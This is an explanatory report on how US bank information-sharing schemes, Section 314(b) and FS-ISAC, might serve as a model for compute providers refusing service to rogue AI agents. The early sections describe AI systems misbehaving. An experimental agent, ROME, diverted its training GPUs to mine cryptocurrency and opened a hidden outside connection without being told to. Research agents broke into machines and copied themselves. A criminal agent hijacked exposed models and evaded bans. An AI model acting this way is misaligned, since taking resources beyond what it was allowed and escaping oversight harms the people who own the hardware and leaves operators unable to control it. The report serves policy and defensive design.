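# Bank information sharing under Section 314(b) and FS-ISAC as a model for compute providers

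## The problem compute providers face and the two bank schemes in outline

A company that rents out computers may suspect that one of its accounts belongs to an AI agent that no person controls. It can close the account, but the agent can then open another with a competitor, which does not know about the suspicion and must detect it independently while the agent keeps running. US banks have a similar problem with money launderers, and they have two ways to share what they know. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets one bank tell another that it suspects a particular customer. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a member-owned non-profit, circulates warnings about attacks on the sector, mostly without naming anyone. Both are obvious models for a scheme among computing companies, though the banks' schemes rest on legal duties that computing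 companies mostly do not have.

### Accounts, agents and what a provider can see

A compute provider is a company that rents out processing power. Compute providers include large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, small hosts with a few racks of GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), and resellers, which buy capacity from a bigger company and rent it to their own customers. Customers rent through an account, a standing arrangement that includes a login, a means of payment and a record of use. A reseller has an account with the bigger company, and the reseller's customers have accounts with the reseller, so the company that owns the machines may never learn who is using them.

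An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. A rogue agent is one that keeps running and acquiring resources without the authority of any accountable person or organisation. An agent that a criminal uses against other people's servers is not rogue in this sense, because there is a person the police can look for. A provider may have trouble telling a rogue agent from a criminal using one, since both could sign up and pay in the same way.

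At sign-up, a provider normally collects a name, an email address and a means of payment, and logs the customer's IP address. After that, it can see usage data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, say that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add the type of chip, the hours of rental and how the machines are connected, all of which a provider needs to know to fill the order and bill for it. The provider may be able to tell from these data whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. It usually does not inspect the workload itself, meaning the customer's code and data. Confidentiality terms hinder inspection, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which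 makes it technically impossible.

Network traffic can still reveal a good deal. Researchers at a laboratory associated with the Chinese retail group Alibaba were training an experimental agent called ROME when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their servers. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Without any instruction to do so, the agent had used GPUs meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. A provider that gets such an alert can tell that something on the account is probably mining, but not whether a person, ordinary malware or an agent is responsible. The ROME team could find out only because the agent was theirs.

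The account holder's name may not help much either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how human attackers already set up cloud accounts, use them and drop them before anyone can investigate. Criminals also run a busy trade in stolen logins, often for accounts their owners have stopped using, and layers of resellers further separate attackers from the provider. So a provider that warns a competitor about an account's named holder may be identifying a victim.

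### How real the threat is

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, gave the worry its usual technical name, "autonomous replication and adaptation". The term refers to an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new difficulties it meets in the wild. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the component skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider.

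The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The strongest models did best at getting money and compute, the stage at which a compute provider deals with the agent as a customer. They struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and then keep their access.

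The UK AI Security Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, because its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and a real agent would have to complete several of them in sequence without detection. In an earlier post on the benchmark, the Institute explained that it used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could, and that success on every component would not guarantee success on the whole. As a rough calculation, an agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure and the need to stay hidden would lower it, but the 60% is not the probability of an escape. The Institute had also seen no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

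Those results are more than a year old, and later experiments have combined more of the steps. Palisade Research, a security laboratory, had agents break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, copy over model weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model) and start a working replica, which then attacked further machines. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, an agent moved through Canada, the US, Finland and India and left a copy in each. Some of the models, including Claude and GPT, have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the weights of Qwen, an open model, instead. The targets had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack.

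In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of the AI company Anthropic asked whether an agent needs a datacenter at all. Anthropic published their results on October 12. A small, 9-billion-parameter model got AI software running on 8 of the 9 types of cheap hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could manage many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when stringing them together. A stronger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests left out some security steps. Critics also object that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments do not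 show self-replication, according to the summary of The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

Even taken at face value, both experiments are only partly relevant to compute providers, because the agents in them seize machines rather than rent them. An agent running on television boxes is not a provider's customer, so providers cannot stop it by refusing service. An agent that breaks into a rented server does appear in a provider's records, but under the name of the customer whose server it took over.

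News searches in October 2026 found no documented case of an agent running on compute that it had obtained for itself. The closest case is a deliberate project, the Automaton, which is a free template for agents from a venture called Conway. The agent checks the balance of its own cryptocurrency wallet, economises when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. It can buy servers from Conway's own marketplace, and Bankless reports that the marketplace requires no account or identity check. Sigil, the project's creator, advertises that the agent needs "no human operator", but someone still has to start it, and Conway wants its business. The marketplace may be a bigger problem than the agent for the design of a refusal scheme, since a seller that advertises the absence of checks is unlikely to join.

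Other cases are partly similar. ROME diverted machines that its developers had given it. The agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI evaluation. In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec used a decoy AI service to capture the instructions of an attack agent operated by human criminals. The agent hunts for unprotected AI models, uses them to plan break-ins and installs cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. By running on strangers' models, the criminals shift the cost to the victim, hide who they are and escape the account bans that a provider would impose, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Bans evidently matter enough to these criminals that they work around them, which suggests that a scheme built on bans might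 hinder them but also that they might evade it.

Laboratories have produced parts of the rogue agent behavior that such a scheme would address, but nobody has yet reported a complete case. This makes the scheme harder to design, because compute providers have no record comparable to the many real cases from which banks learned to recognize laundering.

### The same gap between banks

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. A launderer with $45,000 in cash can avoid triggering a report by depositing $9,000 at each of five banks. Each bank sees one unremarkable deposit, and even if a clerk gets suspicious, that bank has only a fifth of the evidence. Breaking up transactions this way is called "structuring", and Congress has made it a crime. A launderer can also simply switch banks. If one bank closes the account, another that doesn't know about the closure may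 open a new one.

Compute providers are vulnerable to both manoeuvres. Egan and Heim foresaw the first, in which a customer splits a large computing project into pieces and buys the compute for each from a different company. A rogue agent could do this too, but the second, moving to another provider after an account is closed, probably suits it better. It could also open spare accounts in advance.

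The parallel is weaker when it comes to tracing where the money or the agent went. When money leaves a bank by transfer, the bank has a record of which bank received it, so it can often ask just that bank. A provider that closes an agent's account often won't know where the agent went next. The traffic logs may contain the new machine's address if the agent copied itself there directly, but there may be nothing to find if it already had a copy elsewhere. The provider might therefore have to warn every other provider.

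### Section 314(b) and FS-ISAC

Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information with one another about named people, organisations and accounts that they suspect of involvement in money laundering or terrorism. Taking part is voluntary, but institutions that do must first register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the laundering rules, and meet some further conditions. A bank that told a competitor it suspected a customer of laundering would ordinarily risk being sued by the customer, so Congress attached a safe harbor, a rule that shields the bank from liability as long as it keeps to the conditions. In the example above, the suspicious bank could ask the other four about the depositor by name and add up the five deposits.

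FS-ISAC, which financial firms set up in 1999 to warn one another of threats, mostly shares indicators. These are technical traces of harmful activity, such as the internet address of a server that sends fraudulent emails, or a file hash, a short string that identifies a particular malicious file. A member under attack passes on the address, usually without being identified to the others, and they block it. This avoids much of the legal risk because no customer is accused. But indicators go out of date. A day after Symantec's decoy captured the agent's instructions, it received a second request from a different address.

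Neither scheme fits a rogue agent neatly. The agent has no legal name, so a message like those sent under 314(b) would contain an invented or stolen identity. The agent's cryptocurrency wallet, its login key and the files it installs on each new machine are closer to the kind of material shared through FS-ISAC. But providers would share these details so that a competitor would refuse a customer, which is the purpose of 314(b).

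### The duties behind the bank schemes

Congress wrote Section 314(b) for an industry it had regulated for three decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 had imposed record-keeping and reporting duties, and from 1996 banks filed suspicious activity reports, which tell FinCEN confidentially about suspected crimes. The 2001 act that created 314(b) also tightened the rules on identifying customers. Bankers call these duties collectively know your customer (KYC). Egan and Heim list them as they stood in 2023: a bank must have a programme for identifying customers, assess the risk they pose, examine the riskier ones more closely, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, monitor accounts over time and report suspicious activity.

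Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

Sharing under 314(b) depends on all of this. When one bank sends another a customer's name, the name is useful because both banks have checked the customer's documents and already employ staff to spot and record odd behaviour. Compute providers mostly have no comparable duty. In 2023, Egan and Heim found no obligation on US cloud providers to verify customers' identities before selling them access to advanced AI chips. Two providers sharing information may each have only an email address and a card number, and an agent can change both between sign-ups.

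Egan and Heim proposed applying KYC from banking to compute providers, and theirs is the fullest early statement of the comparison. Their main concern was the training of very powerful models, by foreign militaries among others, rather than rogue agents. Their full checks would begin at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million, so only a handful of customers would ever face them. A rogue agent trying only to keep running would use far less. They also suggested lighter identity checks for all customers of rented infrastructure, and these could catch such an agent. They wanted providers to share information to spot buyers who split orders between companies, but warned that antitrust law might get in the way. They mention agents only in a footnote, where they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, and ask that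 whoever rents compute be a legitimate legal entity.

Heim and colleagues widened the argument in 2024 by giving providers four jobs: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers claim and, in some cases, enforcing rules by cutting customers off. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads like a worm. The US government had already taken up part of the idea. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of US providers, and regulators proposed a rule in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule left open an alternative to identity checks, in which providers would form a consortium to work against abuse, possibly with government agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology, with the Cyber Threat Alliance, began studying how such a consortium might work.

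## How a bank shares a suspicion about a named customer

Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act created two ways to share the names of suspects. Under Section 314(a), the government asks banks about a suspect, and the banks must search their records. Under Section 314(b), one bank can ask or warn another, which is free to ignore the message.

Before an investigator can make a 314(a) request, the investigator's agency must certify that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing, according to a FinCEN fact sheet updated in September 2025. If FinCEN approves the request, it posts the suspect's name, address and other identifying details on a secure portal. Banks must then search for any account the suspect has held in the past 12 months and any transaction the suspect made outside an account in the past six months. They must report a match within two weeks, and a bank that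 finds nothing does not reply. A match is only a lead, and the agency still needs a subpoena or other legal process to obtain documents. By September 2, 2025, FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests, of which 7,239 concerned money laundering and 886 terrorism.

Under Section 314(b), a bank can share a customer's name based on its own suspicion and choose whom to tell, without an agency reviewing the evidence first. Congress and FinCEN control who may take part and what they may do with the information. Most of the conditions are in a short rule, 31 CFR 1010.540, *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. The full text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

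### Registering and checking the other side

A firm is eligible if it is a type of financial institution listed in the Bank Secrecy Act and has to run an anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) names banks, casinos, money services businesses, securities brokers, mutual funds, insurers, futures brokers, dealers in jewels and precious metals, credit card operators, finance companies and the government-sponsored housing enterprises. FinCEN can exclude a whole class of firms. An association of institutions is also eligible if every member is.

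Handling money is therefore not enough to qualify. Nicholson's *FinCEN Clears Broker-Dealers, RIAs to Share Suspected Fraud Data in Real Time* counts registered investment advisers among the firms that benefit from FinCEN's latest guidance. But FinCEN has postponed the advisers' anti-money-laundering duties until 2028, according to a Federal Register notice, so an adviser with no other qualifying business seems to be outside the scheme until then.

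Compute providers are also outside the safe harbor. If a bank found that an AI agent was operating one of its accounts, the safe harbor would protect the bank if it warned other registered banks, but not if it warned the company that rents the agent its servers.

Before sharing anything, an eligible firm files a notice with FinCEN through an online portal. The notice lasts for one year, and the firm must file another to continue sharing. In 2020 FinCEN was processing registrations within two business days. It asked each institution for at least one point of contact, though other employees could share information if the institution's policies allowed it. More than 7,000 institutions were taking part at the end of 2019, according to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights*.

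The sender must then take reasonable steps to check that the recipient has also filed a notice. It can check a list that FinCEN provides to registered firms, or ask the recipient. If the sender skips this step or lets its own notice lapse, it loses the safe harbor for what it shares.

### The request or alert, and the reply

FinCEN has no set form for the message. A bank can ask another bank whether it knows a customer or where some money went, or it can just send an alert. The message can be about a person, a company, another kind of organisation or a country.

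A bank needs fairly little evidence to share a suspicion. The rule requires it to suspect activity that "may involve possible terrorist activity or money laundering", where "may" and "possible" each lower the threshold. FinCEN said in 2020 that the bank needs a reasonable basis to believe that the information relates to activity of that kind, but does not have to reach a firm conclusion that the activity is suspicious. The bank can also share information when no transaction has gone through, such as about an attempted payment or an attempt to recruit people to move money.

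The recipient can answer in full, in part or not at all. In a supervisory letter that cites the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve describes sharing as voluntary but repeats that FinCEN strongly encourages it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC's *Notification*, 2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2026) gave similar encouragement on July 9, 2026.

Some lawyers wonder how voluntary 314(b) sharing will remain. McDermott's client alert *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) leaves open whether examiners will expect banks to use 314(b) against fraud. Sidley's *Beyond AML* suggests that examiners may ask whether a bank's sharing policies are too narrow or too slow. Taylor (2026) says in *FinCEN’s Updated 314(b) Guidance* that regulators' expectations have already changed, though he was writing for Verafin, which sells compliance software to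 banks. Such expectations would not give a bank that sends a request a right to an answer.

### What the recipient may do with the information

The rule lets a bank use the information for only three purposes: to identify and, where appropriate, report money laundering or terrorist activity; to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction; and to meet its other duties under the Bank Secrecy Act rules. A bank could not, for example, search the messages for sales leads.

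The second use makes 314(b) a plausible model for refusing service to rogue agents. If Bank A closes a customer's account and the customer then applies to Bank B, Bank B can consider Bank A's suspicion and turn the customer away. The rule does not require it to do so, and there is no common blacklist, so Bank B decides for itself.

Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal*, a commentary for bank compliance staff, warns that one bank's decision to close an account should not automatically become another bank's reason to refuse one. An alert from a monitoring system does not prove wrongdoing, and two accounts may share a device for an innocent reason. The recipient can check the message against its own records, which may include years of ordinary behaviour that the sender has never seen. But it may have hardly any records on a new applicant, so the sender's suspicion is likely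 to influence its decision more.

Every participant must also have procedures to keep the shared information secure and confidential. A bank can meet this requirement with the procedures it already uses under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on the privacy of bank customers. The bank does not have to tell people that it has shared information about them. The Congressional Research Service (2014) summarised the statute as protecting institutions from liability both for disclosing the information and for not notifying the subject.

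### Suspicious activity reports

A bank that shares a suspicion with another bank must still meet any duty to report it to the government. A recipient that is required to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) must file one if the message gives it reason to suspect money laundering or terrorist activity. If the matter is urgent, for instance because the crime is still going on, it must also telephone law enforcement and its regulator immediately. However, Compliance Alliance, citing the federal examiners' manual, says a bank need not file a SAR solely because it has received a 314(b) request.

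A bank may not show another bank its SAR or reveal whether it has filed one. FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports* makes clear that securities brokers also may not reveal that they haven't filed one. FinCEN explained in 2010 that if banks could say so whenever they had filed nothing, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had filed a report.

The facts behind a SAR are a different matter. Banks may share the transactions and documents that led to it, including under 314(b), as America's Credit Unions' *Keeping Secrets* explains. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) gives examples of material that normally does not reveal a SAR:

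- the amounts, dates and parties of a wire transfer
- the owners of an account and what they have told the bank about their business or the source of their money
- alerts from a monitoring system, and research on a customer
- IP addresses, locations and device identification numbers

FinCEN does not treat a log of carefully sized cash deposits as revealing a SAR on its own, even though an informed reader might guess from it that the bank had filed one. It is stricter about a bank's internal analysis. The list of safe examples does not include an analyst's memo that gives an opinion on whether the activity is suspicious or implies that the bank has decided whether to file.

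FinCEN wrote that list for sharing outside 314(b), but it suggests where a 314(b) message could go wrong. A bank may write "We suspect that this account is moving stolen money", which is the sort of statement the section exists to protect, but it may not write "We have reported this account". A cautious bank would write its message from the transaction records rather than the case file.

Banks can speak more openly about a joint SAR, a single report that two or more institutions file about the same activity. The institutions may discuss it freely among themselves, both while considering it and after filing. FinCEN also asks banks to mention in a SAR when 314(b) sharing contributed to it, so that the agency can collect examples of the scheme's benefits.

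### The fact sheets of 2020 and 2026

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet on Section 314(b) with a new one (FinCEN, *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*). The rule itself did not change, but FinCEN wanted banks to use 314(b) more against fraud. Many had been reluctant because they were not confident that the safe harbor covered fraud (American Banker, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). Their doubts were understandable, since the statute and the rule mention only terrorist activity and money laundering (Clyde & Co, *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing*, 2026).

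FinCEN connects fraud to money laundering through the definition of laundering, which broadly means dealing in the proceeds of certain crimes listed by statute, called specified unlawful activities. The list includes mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, so a bank that suspects fraud can also suspect that someone is moving or hiding the proceeds. The bank may share what it knows without identifying which money came from the fraud.

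The two versions differ less than the publicity around the new one might suggest.

| | December 2020 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Fraud appears among the crimes that lead to laundering | A suspicion of fraud is explicitly enough |
| Specific criminal proceeds | The sender need not identify them | The same, with fraud expressly included |
| Timing | No mention of real-time sharing | Banks may share while the activity is happening |
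| Form | Spoken or written | Spoken, written or through an electronic platform |
| Data | Personal data, video footage, IP addresses | Also device numbers, locations, monitoring alerts and decisions to open or close accounts |
| Recipient with no known link to the subject | No explicit answer | Sharing is allowed |
| Foreign recipients | No discussion | Safe harbor only if the recipient meets the rule's definition of a financial institution |

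When the U.S. Treasury announced the change, it gave examples of warning signs that banks can share. A customer may add a new payee and quickly send it a large sum, several accounts may have the same or similar identifying details, or someone may log in to an account from places far apart. RegReport's *FinCEN updates guidance on banks’ USA PATRIOT Act info sharing with others* (2026) notes that FinCEN presented the fact sheet as clarifying real-time sharing, and under what circumstances and how banks can share.

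Morrison Foerster's alert *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes the guidance as a significant broadening, but one that does not change existing rules or laws. Daniel Stipano, a former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told American Banker that the guidance was largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier interpretation. The 2020 text supports him on most points. It already covered personal data, IP addresses, the recruitment of money mules, and fraud as a source of laundered money. Stipano also noted that no court has tested whether the safe harbor extends to fraud. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, put more weight on the new list of data, because banks had been unsure what they could share.

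A bank may now send a name to another registered institution even if it has no reason to think the person has ever dealt with that institution. This is probably the most useful addition for a compute scheme, since a provider often cannot tell where an agent will go next. The 2020 fact sheet arguably allowed such sharing, since a bank could already use shared information to decide whether to open an account, but FinCEN had not said so directly.

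### Recipients in other countries

Section 314(b) generally works only between institutions in the United States. A foreign institution can receive information under the safe harbor only if US law requires it to run an anti-money-laundering programme. McDermott adds that the sender must check the recipient's registration. Many foreign banks will not qualify, including foreign subsidiaries of US banks.

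A US bank that receives information through 314(b) can pass it to a foreign subsidiary for one of the permitted uses. Clyde & Co stresses that the safe harbor does not cover this second step unless the subsidiary itself qualifies, so a bank could be protected when it shares information with a US competitor but not when it shares it with its own London subsidiary.

FinCEN's September 2025 guidance covers sharing outside the safe harbor. The Bank Secrecy Act generally does not stop a US bank from sending facts about customers and transactions to a foreign bank, as long as it does not reveal whether a SAR exists. The guidance does not protect the bank from other laws, so the bank also has to consider federal and state privacy law and the law of the other country. Morrison Foerster reads the 2026 fact sheet as a departure from this guidance, which the firm thought was limited to money laundering,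 terrorist financing and other illicit finance. But the guidance had already named fraudsters among the threats, so the difference looks smaller than the firm suggests.

### Associations and platforms

Two banks can share information by telephone, but this is slow when a dozen banks need it. The rule therefore lets an association send and receive information itself, after it has filed a notice. All the association's members must be eligible financial institutions, but the organisation that runs it need not be.

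FinCEN said in 2020 that a compliance services company could form and operate an association even if it was not a subsidiary or affiliate of any bank. The association can be a limited liability company or only a contract among its members, and it must follow the same conditions on security and permitted uses as the banks. A technology company can therefore build a platform where one bank posts a message and the other members receive it, although the company could not join as a member itself.

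The 2026 fact sheet expressly allows banks to share through electronic platforms in real time. Sidley argues that speed matters because stolen money may have passed through several accounts by the time one bank finishes its internal review. A recipient can also feed the information into its transaction monitoring system, which could flag a new application that matches a shared device number before the applicant has moved any money.

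Automation makes it harder to ensure that each bank decides for itself. A bank still makes its own judgment if a match prompts an employee to look at the account, but if the software rejects every match, the bank has in effect adopted the sender's judgment, which Compliance Alliance warns against. The rule does not specify how much human review a decision needs. Sidley advises banks to settle in advance who may approve a message, what it may contain and how they will document the reason for sharing.

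### A mule account and three banks

A mule account is an account that a scammer uses to move stolen money. Its holder may be an accomplice, or may think that forwarding payments is a legitimate job. Suppose Ms Reed's account at Bank A usually receives little besides her wages. On Monday morning, three strangers pay in a total of $24,000. Someone using her login adds two new payees and sends $14,000 to a company called Larch Trading at Bank B and $9,000 to a Mr Hale at Bank C. The logins come from two distant cities.

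**Bank A contacts the others.** Bank A suspects fraud and can share that suspicion before establishing which payments were stolen. It finds Bank B on FinCEN's list and can call it at once. Bank C's notice expired last month. Bank A can ask whether Bank C has renewed it, but should not discuss Ms Reed with Bank C under 314(b) until Bank C has filed. Bank C files that afternoon and confirms this directly to Bank A, which satisfies the rule.

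Bank A may give Bank B the names of Ms Reed and Larch Trading, the account numbers, the amounts and times of the payments, and the IP addresses used to log in. It may say that it suspects fraud, and ask who controls Larch Trading's account, when the account was opened and whether the $14,000 is still there. Bank A must not reveal whether it has filed a SAR.

**Bank B looks at its own records.** Bank B could decline to answer, but it investigates and finds that Larch Trading opened its account nine days ago from a device that two other customers have used, and that $13,000 of the money has already gone on to Mr Hale at Bank C. Bank B may give all of this to Bank A. Once Bank C has registered, Bank B may also contact it and include what it learned from Bank A, because the purpose is still to identify laundering.

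After its review, Bank B decides to close Larch Trading's account. It may tell the other two banks about that decision. It keeps the two accounts that share the device open for now, because their transactions look normal and it does not yet know why they share it.

**Bank C reaches a different decision.** Mr Hale has now received $22,000 and asked Bank C to send it abroad. Bank C may use the other banks' information to refuse that transfer. But Mr Hale has been a customer for six years, receives a regular salary, and tells the bank he answered an advertisement for a "payments assistant". Bank C thinks he was probably deceived, so it keeps his account open but watches it more closely. Bank A and Bank B may disagree, but they cannot make Bank C close the account.

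Bank C can tell the other two banks what Mr Hale said about the advertisement and where he tried to send the money. It must not tell him or the other banks whether it has filed its own SAR.

**The banks report.** All three banks now have reason to suspect laundering, so they must file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The attempted transfer suggests that the scheme is still running, so they must also telephone law enforcement. They could file separately and keep their reports secret from one another. If they consider a joint SAR instead, they can discuss whether to file it and what to put in it. Bank A's earlier report, if it filed one, stays confidential.

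**Bank A warns a fourth bank.** Bank A also sends an alert to Bank D, which is registered but has never dealt with any of the people involved. The alert may include Larch Trading's name and the device number that Bank B found. If someone uses the same device the following week to apply for a business account, Bank D can consider the alert when deciding whether to refuse the application, ask the applicant for more information or open the account. Bank D has seen none of the original payments, so unless it asks for more information, it has to rely on the application and the alert.

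## How FS-ISAC passes threat information between its members

Bank A could warn Bank D about Larch Trading because it had a suspect to name. Often a bank has no suspect and may know only that a fake copy of its login page is running at a certain internet address, or that a file emailed to its staff contains malware. Other banks can use that information without knowing who is behind the attack or which bank noticed it first. FS-ISAC collects such reports from its members and passes them on.

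### Origins, ownership and funding

In 1998 a presidential directive, PDD-63, called on each critical sector, such as electricity, communications and finance, to set up an organisation for sharing information about cyber threats. Financial firms founded FS-ISAC the following year, and it began to cover physical threats as well after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It grew from 68 members in 2004, most of them large firms, to nearly 7,000 by June 2016, according to *Written Testimony of Mr. Mark G. Clancy, Chief Executive Officer, Soltra* (2016).

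In 2004, Clancy ran Citigroup's security incident response team. Criminals were sending bank customers "phishing" messages to trick them into giving away their passwords. The same criminals were attacking several banks in the same way, so his team exchanged technical details with rival banks. At first this depended on personal trust between people who met often. By 2008 they mostly used email lists, and by 2010 members were sending more information than anyone could use, so Clancy and others started looking for ways to process it with software.

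FS-ISAC now tends to describe its size by its members' assets. Its report *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023) puts these at $100 trillion in more than 75 countries. The members own FS-ISAC and elect its board for three-year terms, according to Leaders' *Protecting The Financial Services Critical Infrastructure and Beyond*. Members and sponsors provide all its funding. Each firm's dues depend on its exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC judges by criteria such as assets and revenue. Small US banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical warnings, without access to the members' platforms.

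### Admission and the contract

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, limit full membership to regulated financial firms and industry associations. Its membership information also lists fintech companies and suppliers of banks' back-office systems. FS-ISAC's staff determine eligibility and use trusted third parties to verify it. Security companies can take part under separate agreements, but vendors of security products cannot use the main platform for threat reports or the members' chat service.

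Regulators cannot access the members' channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting the regulator's own systems. A bank can therefore tell its competitors about an attack without also telling its supervisor, although it may have a separate duty to report the attack.

A new member signs an agreement that binds it to the operating rules. Its employees then create individual profiles with two-factor authentication and may not share their logins. The firm must tell FS-ISAC immediately if one of them leaves. A firm that gives up its membership loses access but must still follow the restrictions on information it has already received.

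### A phishing server, from report to block

Suppose customers of a small credit union receive text messages with a link to a fake login page. The credit union's security analyst finds the server that hosts the page, notes its IP address and discovers that the server also distributes a malicious file. The analyst can enter these details in SHARE, FS-ISAC's platform for threat reports, or email them to FS-ISAC's staff. FS-ISAC wants reports of what firms have experienced themselves, so a news article about phishing does not count as a submission unless the member can connect it to an incident of its own.

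The analyst also gives the report a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which determines how far recipients may pass it on. FS-ISAC's software checks who sent the report, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. It might find that another member reported the same IP address the week before. An analyst in FS-ISAC's Global Intelligence Office also assesses the report and prepares it for release as an alert.

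The alert describes the threat, how severe it is and what members can do about it. It does not name the credit union unless the credit union has explicitly agreed. SHARE sends alerts to preset groups, which may be based on region, type of firm or membership tier.

The credit union is anonymous to the other members but not to FS-ISAC, which has checked where the report came from. Doug Johnson, then on FS-ISAC's board, described it as a trusted third party that lets members share without attribution (*Testimony of Doug Johnson*, 2014). A firm can therefore warn others without revealing that criminals have attacked it, and recipients have some assurance that the report came from a real member. Members can also talk directly on CONNECT, a chat platform, and a firm can request copies of what its own employees have posted there.

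A bank that receives the alert can block the IP address on its network, search its logs for any computer that has already contacted that address, and scan its computers for the malicious file. Clancy stresses the need to check past activity, because an indicator may come from a break-in that began 300 days ago. A bank that only starts watching for the indicator today could miss the same break-in on its own network. Some firms that receive the details of a malicious file lack the tools to scan their computers for it.

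An indicator can also be wrong, or harmless in some settings. Members want to share quickly, while the information is still useful, but the first reports are often incomplete. Investigators may also include traces of normal computer activity that only coincided with an attack. Clancy therefore wants recipients to be able to ask the source for details and send back corrections. When an alert is unattributed, recipients presumably have to do this through FS-ISAC.

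These weaknesses are tolerable when the recipient only blocks an address, because it can usually undo the block within minutes. They would matter more if a compute provider closed an account based on an unattributed alert. The customer might ask for the evidence, and the provider would not know who had it.

### What the four colours allow

FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* defines each label by the reason for using it and by who may receive the information.

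| Label | When a source may use it | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Misuse could harm someone's privacy, reputation or operations, so the audience must be tightly controlled | Only the audience that the source specifies |
| AMBER | Acting on the information effectively requires support, but there are risks if it spreads beyond the organisations involved | The recipient's own staff who need to know, and service providers that have a contractual duty to keep it confidential |
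| GREEN | The information is useful to all participants and to peers in the broader community | Other members, service providers under contract, and trusted partners in government and critical infrastructure, but not through public channels |
| WHITE | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse | Anyone, subject to copyright |

A report without a label counts as AMBER. A bank may not forward an AMBER report, even to another member, but it may give it to the cloud company that hosts its systems if that company is bound by contract to keep it confidential. The company may use the report to protect that bank, but may not warn another cloud company. If compute providers copied the protocol, they would need to label most messages GREEN or name every provider as a recipient, because any of them could be an agent's next host.

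The labels mainly govern who may see the information, whereas the Section 314(b) rules also list the purposes for which a bank may use it. A separate FS-ISAC confidentiality clause broadly limits use of the information to reducing risk in members' own organisations and meeting legal requirements.

Contract law makes the labels binding. If a member passes on an AMBER report and a dispute follows, a single arbitrator hears it in New York, Paris or Singapore, depending on where the parties are based. The parties must normally keep even the existence of the case secret. Members can be expelled under the operating rules for breaching the antitrust guidelines, but the rules set no specific penalty for ignoring a TLP label. Losing their peers' trust is probably a greater risk to members than arbitration.

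A subpoena or other legal order can override a label. If the law permits, a member that receives one must make reasonable efforts to warn FS-ISAC before disclosing the information, so that FS-ISAC and others can ask a court to limit the disclosure. FS-ISAC also exchanges information with government bodies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It promises never to give them a member's information without the member's explicit permission, and it does not identify the member.

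### STIX, TAXII and the automated repository

An employee can copy the phishing server's address from an alert into the bank's firewall, but this takes too long when there are thousands of addresses. According to Dark Reading, Clancy estimated in 2014 that firms took an average of seven hours to evaluate each threat. Two technical standards let computers do part of this work.

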